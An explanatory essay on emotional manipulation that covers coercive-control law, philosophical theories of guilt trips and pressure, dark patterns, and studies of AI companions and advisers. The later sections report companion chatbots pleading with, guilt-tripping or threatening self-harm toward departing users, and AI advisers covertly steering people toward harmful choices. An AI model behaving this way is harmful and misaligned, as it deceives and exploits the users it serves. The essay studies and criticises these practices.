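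It isn't even clear whose description of the parent to trust. In a Taiwanese study, *Transactional associations of child irritability and anxiety with parent psychological control*, parents and children answered the same questions about guilt and the withdrawal of love. Their answers correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27, and on average the parents reported less psychological control than the children did. Parents may not notice what they are doing, as Forward would expect, or may not want to admit it. Unhappy children may also be quicker to see a tired parent as cold. If so, studies in which the child rates both the parenting and the symptoms will overstate the link between them.

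### When it becomes a crime

A pattern of threats can be illegal. In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim, which means that they fear violence on at least two occasions or suffer serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. Since 2023 the offence has also covered former partners and relatives who live apart.

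The law therefore applies to a pattern of behaviour rather than single remarks. This fits the accounts of abused women collected in Socialcaretalk's *Coercive Controlling Behaviour*, where control often looked caring and romantic at first and increased gradually. One unpleasant conversation about an evening class wouldn't make Liz's husband guilty, but he might be if he reacted the same way to her friends, job and phone calls until she was too distressed to leave the house without his permission.

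The offence covers people who ought to have known that their behaviour would have a serious effect, as well as those who did know, so it isn't enough for him to say that he meant no harm. It doesn't cover parents' treatment of their children under 16, which other laws deal with. It also doesn't cover the sulking of Mara's colleague, who is neither her partner nor her relative.

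## When an appeal to emotion is manipulation

Mara's colleague breaks no law by sulking, but many people would still call her manipulative. It isn't obvious what they would mean, since decent people also try to influence each other's feelings.

Daniel has taken £2,000 from his grandmother's savings and spent it. His sister Amy rings and tells him that their grandmother now wears her coat indoors because she is afraid of the heating bill. Daniel feels terrible and starts paying the money back.

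Ruth wants to spend her birthday quietly at home. Her mother rings, says that Ruth's aunts will be heartbroken, and wonders aloud how she managed to raise such a selfish daughter. Ruth feels terrible and agrees to a party.

Both callers choose words that will hurt, and both get what they want by making someone feel guilty. Yet Amy seems to be behaving as a good sister should, while Ruth's mother seems to be manipulating her. The provisional definition of manipulation as objectionable influence doesn't explain the difference, because we can apply it only after deciding which call is objectionable. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what makes such influence objectionable. Guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are good tests of these theories, since most people would count typical cases of all three as manipulation.

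### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) describes a case that fits this definition. Suppose you want your boss to be furious with Yusuf, and you know that your boss suspects Yusuf of every blunder. You report a blunder and mention only a few sentences later that Zoe was responsible. The boss gets angry with Yusuf immediately, and some of the anger survives the correction. Everything you said was true, and the boss probably won't notice that the order of your sentences made the difference.

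But Ruth knows what her mother is doing. Peer pressure works only on someone who expects the group to disapprove, and nobody gives in to a threat they haven't noticed. The definition therefore excludes most guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

Radim Belohrad has suggested that manipulators hide their intentions. The encyclopedia gives the counterexamples of teenagers who urge a friend to smoke and a child who nags for a new phone, who are all open about what they want. One could reply that people often hide a deeper motive; perhaps Ruth's mother wants the party to impress her sisters. But she would still be manipulating Ruth if she openly admitted this and then went on about selfish daughters.

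### Moving an emotion in the wrong direction

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision. A person's strongest desire should be to do what they think there is most reason to do. Emotions should be fitting, and they should make something stand out only as much as it matters to the decision. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

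This explains the two phone calls well. Daniel has done something seriously wrong and doesn't feel guilty enough, so Amy moves his guilt closer to what the theft merits. Ruth has done nothing wrong, so her mother is making her feel guilty about plans that merit no guilt. In a similar example to Amy's call, Noggle has someone describe starving children in vivid detail because the listener isn't giving their suffering enough weight. This is legitimate influence rather than manipulation, even though the description isn't an argument.

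Philosophers call this the trickery theory, though the manipulator needn't tell any lies. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so he hasn't changed her beliefs. He is trying to make his preference count for more than it should. Noggle also imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. Her anxiety may be fitting, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, so Jack is deliberately producing an incidental emotion.

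Open pressure is harder for the theory to explain. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Klenk also describes Taylor, who lives in a student fraternity because it is cheap. Taylor hates drinking but does it because he feels he has to if he wants to keep his room. Carola may be right to be frightened, and Taylor may be right that his room depends on his drinking. If so, nobody has given either of them a false belief or an unfitting emotion.

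Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist comments to enrage his opponents, knowing that their outrage will annoy undecided voters and win him support. The opponents' anger is fitting, but he has still used it to get them to help his campaign.

Cohen argues that even fitting guilt can result from manipulation, because societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, in what circumstances and how hard. Suppose Amy brought up their grandmother's coat at every family dinner, in front of Daniel's new girlfriend. If this made his guilt excessive, Noggle would agree that she was manipulating him. But Daniel might be so thick-skinned that it took several humiliating dinners to make him feel as guilty as he should. Noggle could then say that Amy was being cruel but not manipulative, which seems reasonable. So this case is a weaker objection to the trickery theory than Mark's threat is.

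### Pressure that falls short of coercion

Other philosophers start with cases like Taylor's. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, cited in the encyclopedia, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best treatment, but finds it awkward to refuse and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her colleagues count this as manipulation because the doctor is neither persuading nor coercing the patient.

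Michael Kligman and Charles Culver similarly think that influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and puts pressure on whatever motives seem easiest to exploit. On this view, Mara's colleague manipulates her by threatening a month of silence, though Mark's threat may be serious enough to count as coercion.

The trickery theory explains some cases of manipulation that the pressure theory can't. In another of Noggle's examples, Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. Paul dislikes her and tries to make Peter angry with her, when only disappointment would be fitting. Peter would face no penalty for staying calm, so Paul isn't pressuring him, but he is clearly manipulating him.

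We can't distinguish the original phone calls by pressure either. Amy's description of the coat makes doing nothing very uncomfortable for Daniel, perhaps more uncomfortable than refusing the party would be for Ruth. We need more than the amount of pressure to tell whether it is acceptable.

According to the encyclopedia, several philosophers have defined manipulation roughly as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

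### Is giving in to pressure a mistake?

*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that manipulative pressure and trickery are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. A trick gives the target a faulty belief or emotion. Pressure, on this view, works only if the target acts against their own judgement of what is best (akrasia). Noggle defends the same theory in a book published in 2025. The theory describes nagging well. A father with good reasons not to buy his son a phone may refuse forty times and then buy it, still thinking he shouldn't.

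It is less clear that Mara acts akratically. If her colleague is likely enough to carry out the threat, refusing would be worse for Mara than taking the shift. So she concludes that she had better take it, and does. She may resent this, but she isn't acting against her judgement. The theory then seems to imply that her colleague hasn't manipulated her, although emotional blackmail is a standard example of manipulation.

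Noggle could reply that Mara should look further ahead, since giving in now may invite more demands and leave her worse off overall. If she knows this and gives in anyway because she can't face tomorrow's silence, she is acting against her own better judgment (akrasia). If she hasn't thought about the later demands, she is mistaken about what is relevant. Many people who give in to emotional blackmail probably make one of these mistakes.

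But some colleagues would punish every refusal and never learn. If Mara's is one of them, giving in would be her better policy, at least while she has to work with this person. The colleague would still seem to be manipulating her. Otherwise, the same month of silence would be manipulation when it worked on a weak-willed nurse but not when it worked on a clear-headed one, which is hard to accept. Noggle's encyclopedia entry says that it remains to be seen whether people will find the claim about akrasia convincing.

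Massimo Renzo (2025), whose view the encyclopedia also describes, thinks that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. The victim either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This describes Ruth's case well, because her mother could not have made her feel guilty if she didn't care about her aunts. Renzo's theory is harder to apply to Mara, because her colleague's threat gives her a real reason to take the shift and she responds to it sensibly. Nobody would object to her considering overtime pay if the manager offered it, so she doesn't have to decide on the merits of the shift alone. Renzo would therefore need to explain which added reasons interfere with a decision. The answer probably depends on what a colleague is entitled to do, as does the answer to what counts as a threat.

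Cohen thinks that the search for a definition is a mistake, and gives further examples of manipulation that doesn't lead its target astray. In one, a beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity. He is in no hurry, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to set a good example, so he gives. He has acted on his own values and made no mistake, but the beggar chose the moment when the father would find it hardest to refuse. Some people would call this clever begging instead of manipulation, so the example isn't decisive.

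According to the encyclopedia, Cohen concludes that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary. On this view, an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating someone like a machine. Relevant features include getting inside the target's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, hiding what one is doing, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Mara's colleague hides very little, but she exploits Mara's wish to be liked and acts in a way friends aren't supposed to. Amy also gets inside Daniel's head, but a family would expect somebody to make that call.

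This handles the examples flexibly, but it won't settle many arguments, because two people could agree about every feature of the chocolate shop case and still disagree about how much each one counts. The debate continues in an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, which De Marco and Davies (2026) introduce in *Manipulation*. Four other authors are due to comment on the exchange in March 2027.

Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify which feature of the influence made somebody complain and ask whether it is objectionable. In Mara's case, people who disagree about the word "manipulation" can still agree that her colleague is threatening to punish a reasonable refusal.

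### Manipulation for someone's own good

Manipulation can probably benefit its target, although Ruth's mother and Mara's colleague both leave theirs worse off. The encyclopedia describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend, Irving, manipulates her into staying away. Suppose he tells her that her sister would never get over it if she went back, when her sister has said nothing of the kind. Tonya feels guilty at the thought of going back, and stays away. Her guilt is unfitting but strategically rational. Most people would forgive Irving but would probably still say that he had manipulated her.

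On Barnhill's 2014 version of the trickery theory, a manipulator makes someone fall short of an ideal for belief, desire or emotion in a way that either typically isn't in the person's interests or probably isn't in this context. Klenk takes this to mean that manipulation must hurt the target. But the word "typically" seems to allow Irving's act to count as manipulation even if it helps Tonya, because inventing a relative's distress is usually bad for the person who hears about it.

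Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a case that is harder to fit Barnhill's definition. A severely depressed patient is struggling to make the decision that matches their own considered judgement. People often respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although they mean the same thing, so the doctor picks the wording that will lead the patient to that decision. Gorin counts this as manipulation, even though it helps the patient choose rationally. It seems simpler to say that harm makes manipulation worse than to include harm in the definition.

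### Manipulating someone without meaning to

Ruth's mother may sincerely believe that a daughter who avoids her aunts ought to feel awful. If so, she isn't manipulating Ruth according to Noggle's 1996 theory, because whether someone manipulates depends on what that person takes the ideal settings to be. Noggle defends this by comparing manipulation with lying. A person who says something false isn't lying if they believe it, and in the same way a person who arouses excessive guilt isn't manipulating if they think the guilt is fitting. He accepts that many sulking children sincerely think they deserve more attention, and he would call them selfish rather than manipulative.

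An advantage of this view is that people can find out whether they are manipulating someone by examining their own intentions. But people are good at convincing themselves that others owe them something, and this view would excuse those who are best at it.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne's description makes it plausible that she is manipulating them. Marcia Baron likewise argues that someone is manipulative if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it, even if they don't realise they are doing this.

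Klenk's own theory also fits Joan, because it defines manipulation by what the influencer fails to care about. Unlike a persuader, a manipulator picks whatever method works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons for doing something. If all Amy wanted was the money back, and she would have mentioned the coat even if it had done nothing to help Daniel understand what he had done, then she was manipulating him, even though his guilt was fitting.

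The drawback is that Klenk's theory covers much harmless behaviour. Someone who smiles at a clerk to get better service isn't trying to reveal reasons, but Cohen thinks it would be odd to call this manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers and joking friends often manipulate each other, but says there is frequently nothing wrong with it.

Whether Joan meant to make her relatives feel guilty affects how much we should blame her. It matters less to the relatives, who have to deal with the same guilt either way.

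### Why it is wrong when it is wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb by playing on a captured terrorist's emotions, most people would want him to do it. Some would say there is still a moral reason not to, but that the lives at stake outweigh it. In other cases there seems to be no such reason, as when a playwright makes an audience cry. Baron's view allows both possibilities. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. This partly reflects how broadly Cohen uses the word, and we still need to explain what is wrong with the guilt trip and the month of silence.

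Part of the explanation is that they do harm. Mara ends up exhausted, and Ruth has a miserable birthday. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives an argument about welfare that applies even when the manipulator means well. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator replaces a well-informed person's choice with that of someone who may lack important information. Mara's colleague, for example, has little idea how tired she is. But this argument shows only that manipulation is risky. If Irving knows better than Tonya, it gives him no reason to look for an honest way to help her, and he seems to have such a reason.

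Many philosophers say that manipulation undermines autonomy, roughly a person's ability to run their life by their own judgement. Sarah Buss objected in 2005 that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that the manipulator usually relies on their doing so. She also denied that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since people falling in love often manipulate each other and may even need to.

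Defenders of autonomy can answer that a person may keep the ability to choose and still lose some control over the result. Ruth decides to have the party, but with a mistaken idea of what she owes her aunts, so she is less able to live as she wants to. Defenders can also say that the kinds of manipulation lovers would welcome aren't wrong. These replies are good, but Tonya is a harder case, because Irving is protecting a decision that she made autonomously. They could say that he undermines her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run, which would explain why an honest method would have been better.

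Renzo bases his explanation on Kant's principle that we shouldn't treat people merely as means. A manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons as a tool. The more conscientious Ruth is, for example, the better her mother's guilt trip works. Renzo extends this to well-meant manipulation. Irving wants what is good for Tonya, but he still imposes that goal on her instead of letting her decide whether and how to pursue it. This explains why people can feel insulted when they discover that someone manipulated them for their own good.

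Sophie Gibert (2023) doubts that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right. Irving's lie, for example, might violate Tonya's right not to be deceived. But it is difficult to find such a right in every case without inventing one for the purpose. Suppose Ruth's mother has made no threats and is telling the truth when she says the aunts would be heartbroken. It is hard to name a right she has violated other than a right not to be manipulated, and appealing to that right would make the explanation circular.

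In a 2003 paper on manipulation, Greenspan places the wrong in the relationship between the two people. She argues that objectionable manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, rather like price-fixing. We naturally adjust to other people's moods, and we trust them not to take advantage of this. One of her examples is a man who always raises serious administrative questions just before your class, looking so agitated that you become agitated too and agree. Eventually you notice the pattern and start refusing. Greenspan thinks he still wrongs you, because he forces a distraction into your thinking even when you ignore it.

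Greenspan also discusses people who leave someone with only one choice that seems moral. A student who can't cope with a course might make the teacher feel responsible for the problem. The teacher may know exactly what is happening and may be glad, in general, to be a responsible person. But the teacher can fairly resent the student's use of this trait to control the choice. Any virtue, including politeness and sympathy, can leave a person open to this.

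Often the manipulator keeps the terms of the exchange vague so that nobody can object to them. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a kindness, on the grounds that he could have assigned something worse, and expects his staff to treat him as their benefactor. Similarly, Mara's colleague never says that her friendship depends on Mara giving up one weekend a month. If she did, Mara could tell her that the condition was ridiculous.

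This account has the advantage of allowing for differences between relationships. A friend who cheers you up by steering the conversation towards the good things in your life is doing what friends should do. An employee who lets the boss think the idea was the boss's own, or a lonely grandmother who tells her grandson how long the week has felt, may be making up for unfair terms. But applying the account requires knowing what terms would be fair. Ruth's mother may think her daughter owes her at least a party, and Greenspan offers no general rule for settling that disagreement.

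Greenspan adds that a manipulator may not care about respecting people as rational, but needs their trust to keep manipulating them. Mara may never persuade her colleague that the silences are unfair, but she can stop treating every request as one from a friend.

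## Emotional appeals made by apps and AI companions

Companies can also use software to put emotional pressure on people. A simple example is confirmshaming, which means wording an opt-out button to shame whoever clicks it. A shop might offer a discount in return for an email address, and anyone who declines has to click "No, I like paying full price." Confirmshaming is a type of dark pattern, a design that steers users towards choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which examined about 11,000 shopping websites, found confirmshaming most often in pop-up boxes that asked for an email address.

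### Does a shaming button work?

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022) describes the first of two experiments that Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri ran on large samples of American adults. They told participants that they had been enrolled in a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. In the control group, 11% accepted the plan. A second group saw an accept button marked "recommended" and an "Other options" button, which led to a screen where they could decline only by choosing "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history." In this group, 26% accepted. A third group also had to get through several more screens, some with countdown timers, and 42% accepted.

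These figures don't show how much the shaming contributed, because the second group also faced an extra screen and a recommendation. The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested the wording separately. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in an article with the same title, report that this kind of loaded wording worked moderately well, though hiding the price in small print worked better.

The shaming button didn't put people in a worse mood than a plain "Decline" did, so they may not have felt much shame. The wording may have worked by changing what declining seemed to mean. Someone can care about their credit history and still think the plan is poor value, but they can't express that by clicking the button. The long series of screens in the first experiment was riskier for a company. About 13% of that group expressed anger, compared with 6% of the control group, and 11% abandoned the survey.

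### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. The companies that make these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they usually gain when people chat longer. Users often say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, which gives the software a chance to respond.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 replies to a goodbye, 200 from each of six popular apps. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the reply was manipulative. They counted 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness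 app run by a public benefit corporation.

De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 374 out of 1,200, or about 31%. They also judged the apps quite strictly. The most common tactic they counted was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a party host might do without manipulating anyone.

They then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. They had each participant chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

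| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out: there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: Jessie "grabs" the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond: Jessie didn't get an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
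| Neediness: Jessie exists only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The most effective kept them for about 80 extra seconds. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but that figure is high partly because the control group sent almost nothing after saying goodbye.

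### Why guilt didn't explain the effect

The needy reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", looks like an attempt to make people feel guilty. The researchers asked participants how guilty, curious and angry they had felt on reading the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then estimated how much of each reply's effect came through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the one more thing. Anger helped explain why people who got any of the five replies wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, which would make sense if they sent a quick complaint and left. The researchers detected no effect through guilt or expected enjoyment.

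Many people also replied out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving. Overall, 43% were polite, rising to 54% among those who got the needy reply. One participant assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Some of this politeness may come from guilt that the questions didn't measure. They covered guilt that people had already felt, but a participant might have written a kind reply because she expected to feel bad if she left without a word.

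A short chat with a stranger is also a poor test of guilt, as De Freitas and colleagues recognise. If guilt mainly protects relationships, 15 minutes with Jessie gave people little to protect. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, which gave them an excuse for leaving and, on Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model, less reason to feel guilty. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it made no difference whether the chat lasted five minutes or 15, but that experiment tested only the fear-of-missing-out reply. These experiments show that software can delay people without making them feel guilty, but not that guilt would fail with someone who had talked to the same companion every night for a year.

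### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply from a fictional app, then rated their reactions on 100-point scales. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that described grabbing the user's arm. The last two replies also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued.

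The fear-of-missing-out reply did no worse than the neutral one on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative. It had also kept people longest in the earlier experiment. A company that cared only about keeping its users would therefore do better to make them curious than to plead with them. But these participants were imagining how they would react, and real users might put up with more from a companion they were fond of.

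### People who have used a companion for months

Nobody seems to have repeated the farewell experiment with long-term users. Most of what we know about them comes from interviews and online posts, in which they mention guilt quite often. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who described guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting their account.

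Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and he asked repeatedly whether she meant it, while she kept swearing that she did. Another woman's companion sent jealous messages about her boyfriend, so she started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". A third tried to break up with a companion that another user had based on a book character with a mental illness, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

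This resembles the emotional blackmail between people that Forward describes, including the threat of self-harm. The woman who renamed her boyfriend changed what she said to avoid an unpleasant reaction, much as Mara might with her colleague.

People can feel guilty towards a companion even when they know it is software. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on chatbots, quotes a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". If the chatbot has no feelings to hurt, this guilt is unfitting. Like the nervous flyer's fear, it persists despite what the person believes.

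These accounts show that some long-term users feel guilty, but not how many, or how often guilt stops them from leaving. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online forums and by contacting those who had posted about their relationships, so they may have heard from people with unusually dramatic stories. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with other people, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial didn't test guilt appeals, but it gives reason to doubt that companions are addictive for most people.

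### AI advisers with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also influence decisions that have nothing to do with it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to consider imaginary financial or emotional problems, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, then rated them again.

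The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second was told to steer people covertly towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
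| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

In Sabour and colleagues' study, an adviser with a hidden aim increased harmful switches by nearly the same amount for financial and emotional decisions (33 and 30 percentage points, compared with a neutral adviser). The researchers conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotional problems, but people made more harmful switches about money even with the neutral adviser.

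The set of tactics made little difference to how often people switched, perhaps because the second adviser was already persuasive without it. The experiment also had only about 39 people for each combination of adviser and type of problem, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The study provides even less evidence about guilt, because the third adviser used guilt trips in only 5% of its replies about emotional problems and 2% of those about money. It tried to make people feel good much more often, in 46% and 30% of its replies respectively. Most participants called the manipulative advisers helpful. They were not asked whether an adviser had a hidden motive, but 29% of those who discussed money with the third adviser mentioned signs of one, compared with about 10% of those who discussed emotional problems with it.

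The decisions were imaginary, so people may have taken less care than they would with their own money. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and such people could be easier to manipulate. The experiment shows what an AI adviser can do when someone tells it to manipulate people, but it didn't measure how often commercial advisers do so.

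### Can software manipulate people without intending to?

Sabour and colleagues told their advisers to manipulate people, but De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for the farewells in the companion apps or whether the farewells emerged from the way the companies trained their models.

If a company's software tests thousands of goodbyes and automatically keeps the ones that hold users longest, it might end up with pleas to stay, even though nobody at the company ever thought about guilt. The audit gives a little evidence that the apps' goodbyes had not been tuned this carefully, because the most common tactic was one of the least effective in the experiment.

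On Noggle's 1996 theory, software can't manipulate anyone if it has no views about what people ought to believe, want or feel. The company behind the software can't either, if its staff never read the messages. This seems too generous to a company that chose not to read them.

On Klenk's theory, the software that tests goodbyes seems to manipulate people, because it keeps whatever works without taking their reasons into account. The software may not be at fault for this, since it can't care about anyone's reasons, but the people who run the company could have cared. They chose to reward messages for keeping users longer, whether or not the users had a good reason to stay. If they carry on after someone shows them the pleading messages, they are also reckless in Baron's sense.

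Researchers who study dark patterns often define them without reference to the designer's intention. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps and found substantial dark patterns in all of them. They count a design as a dark pattern if it changes people's choices or information in a way that benefits the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent". This lets a regulator judge an app by what it does to users without having to prove what the company intended, though it doesn't establish who is to blame.

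### What the law says

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to intention. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
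3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Act's preamble, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that manipulative farewells fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. They may be right, but an extra minute of chat is hardly significant harm. The ban would more likely apply to a companion that used guilt to make a lonely user give up treatment or hand over her savings.

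California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is an AI. The company must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When it knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law has no specific rule against making users feel guilty about leaving.

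California's privacy law comes closer to dealing with shaming buttons. As Strahilevitz explains, it doesn't count agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent, and it defines dark patterns partly by their effect on people's choices. Strahilevitz also proposes a rule against companies describing one permissible option in more negative emotional language than another. This would forbid a button labelled "I don't care about protecting my data", but it is harder to apply to a companion that says it will be lonely.

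The reminders in SB 243 could help a child who has started to think the companion is a person. They would probably do less for the user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because that user already knew the chatbot wasn't real.

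## How people can resist emotional pressure without ignoring emotion

People can resist emotional pressure by preparing before anyone makes an appeal, changing how they respond to an emotion while they feel it, or waiting before they act on it. Checking the facts usually isn't enough, because a feeling can persist even when someone knows it doesn't fit the situation. Ignoring emotion isn't a good solution either, since people who feel too little also seem to make bad decisions.

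### Preparing for an appeal

If a friend warns Mara that her colleague is about to ask her to work another weekend, she can remind herself that she has worked the last two. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the research on such warnings in two meta-analyses. Once the appeal arrived, people who had been warned tended to strengthen their own case and resist. When the topic mattered to them, they did so even before the appeal. When they cared less about it, they moved towards the other side's view before hearing the appeal, perhaps because having already agreed is less embarrassing than being persuaded.

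Advance warning of an appeal also lets people avoid it. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2009), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, organised a door-to-door collection and left flyers at some houses saying exactly when the collector would call. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 10% and 25%. When it included a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, donations to the charity fell by 30%, mainly because fewer people gave less than $10. The researchers estimated that refusing a collector for an in-state charity was as unpleasant as losing $3.50, so some people had probably been giving a few dollars to avoid saying no.

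Psychological inoculation warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them a weak example, so that they will recognise the technique later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested a 90-second video about emotionally manipulative language in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. People who watched it were better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones than people who watched an unrelated video, by 0.49 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.67 in a repeat a year later. The effect was much smaller when YouTube users saw the video as an advertisement and answered a single question within a day. If half of them would have answered correctly without the video, it raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points.

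These tests asked people to look for manipulation, but in everyday life nobody usually prompts us to. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed the same video to people who were scrolling through a simulated feed and could like or share the posts. Across four experiments with 3,832 participants, the video reduced sharing in only one, where the feed contained only artificial posts written to test for emotional manipulation. Even there, the effect was only 0.16 standard deviations. People seem to find it much easier to recognise a technique when asked about it than to notice it unprompted.

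Inoculation could also make people too suspicious, though the evidence is mixed. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculated people believed false information 0.36 standard deviations less and true information 0.20 standard deviations more. But *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites other studies in which inoculation may have made people more inclined to call any statement false. The risk is probably greater between friends, where nobody can look up the right answer. If Mara treats every sigh as a tactic, a colleague who really is exhausted may stop telling her so.

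Mara could instead adopt a rule, such as never agreeing to an extra shift on the spot. She can choose the rule when she is calm and follow it without having to recognise a guilt trip. A colleague is also less likely to take "I always check my diary first" as a personal rejection. The evidence for this approach is indirect, but Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted a group much better after writing down their own answers. The drawback is that a fixed rule applies equally to an emergency and a swimming competition. If Mara makes an exception for emergencies, a colleague who knows this has a reason to call any request an emergency.
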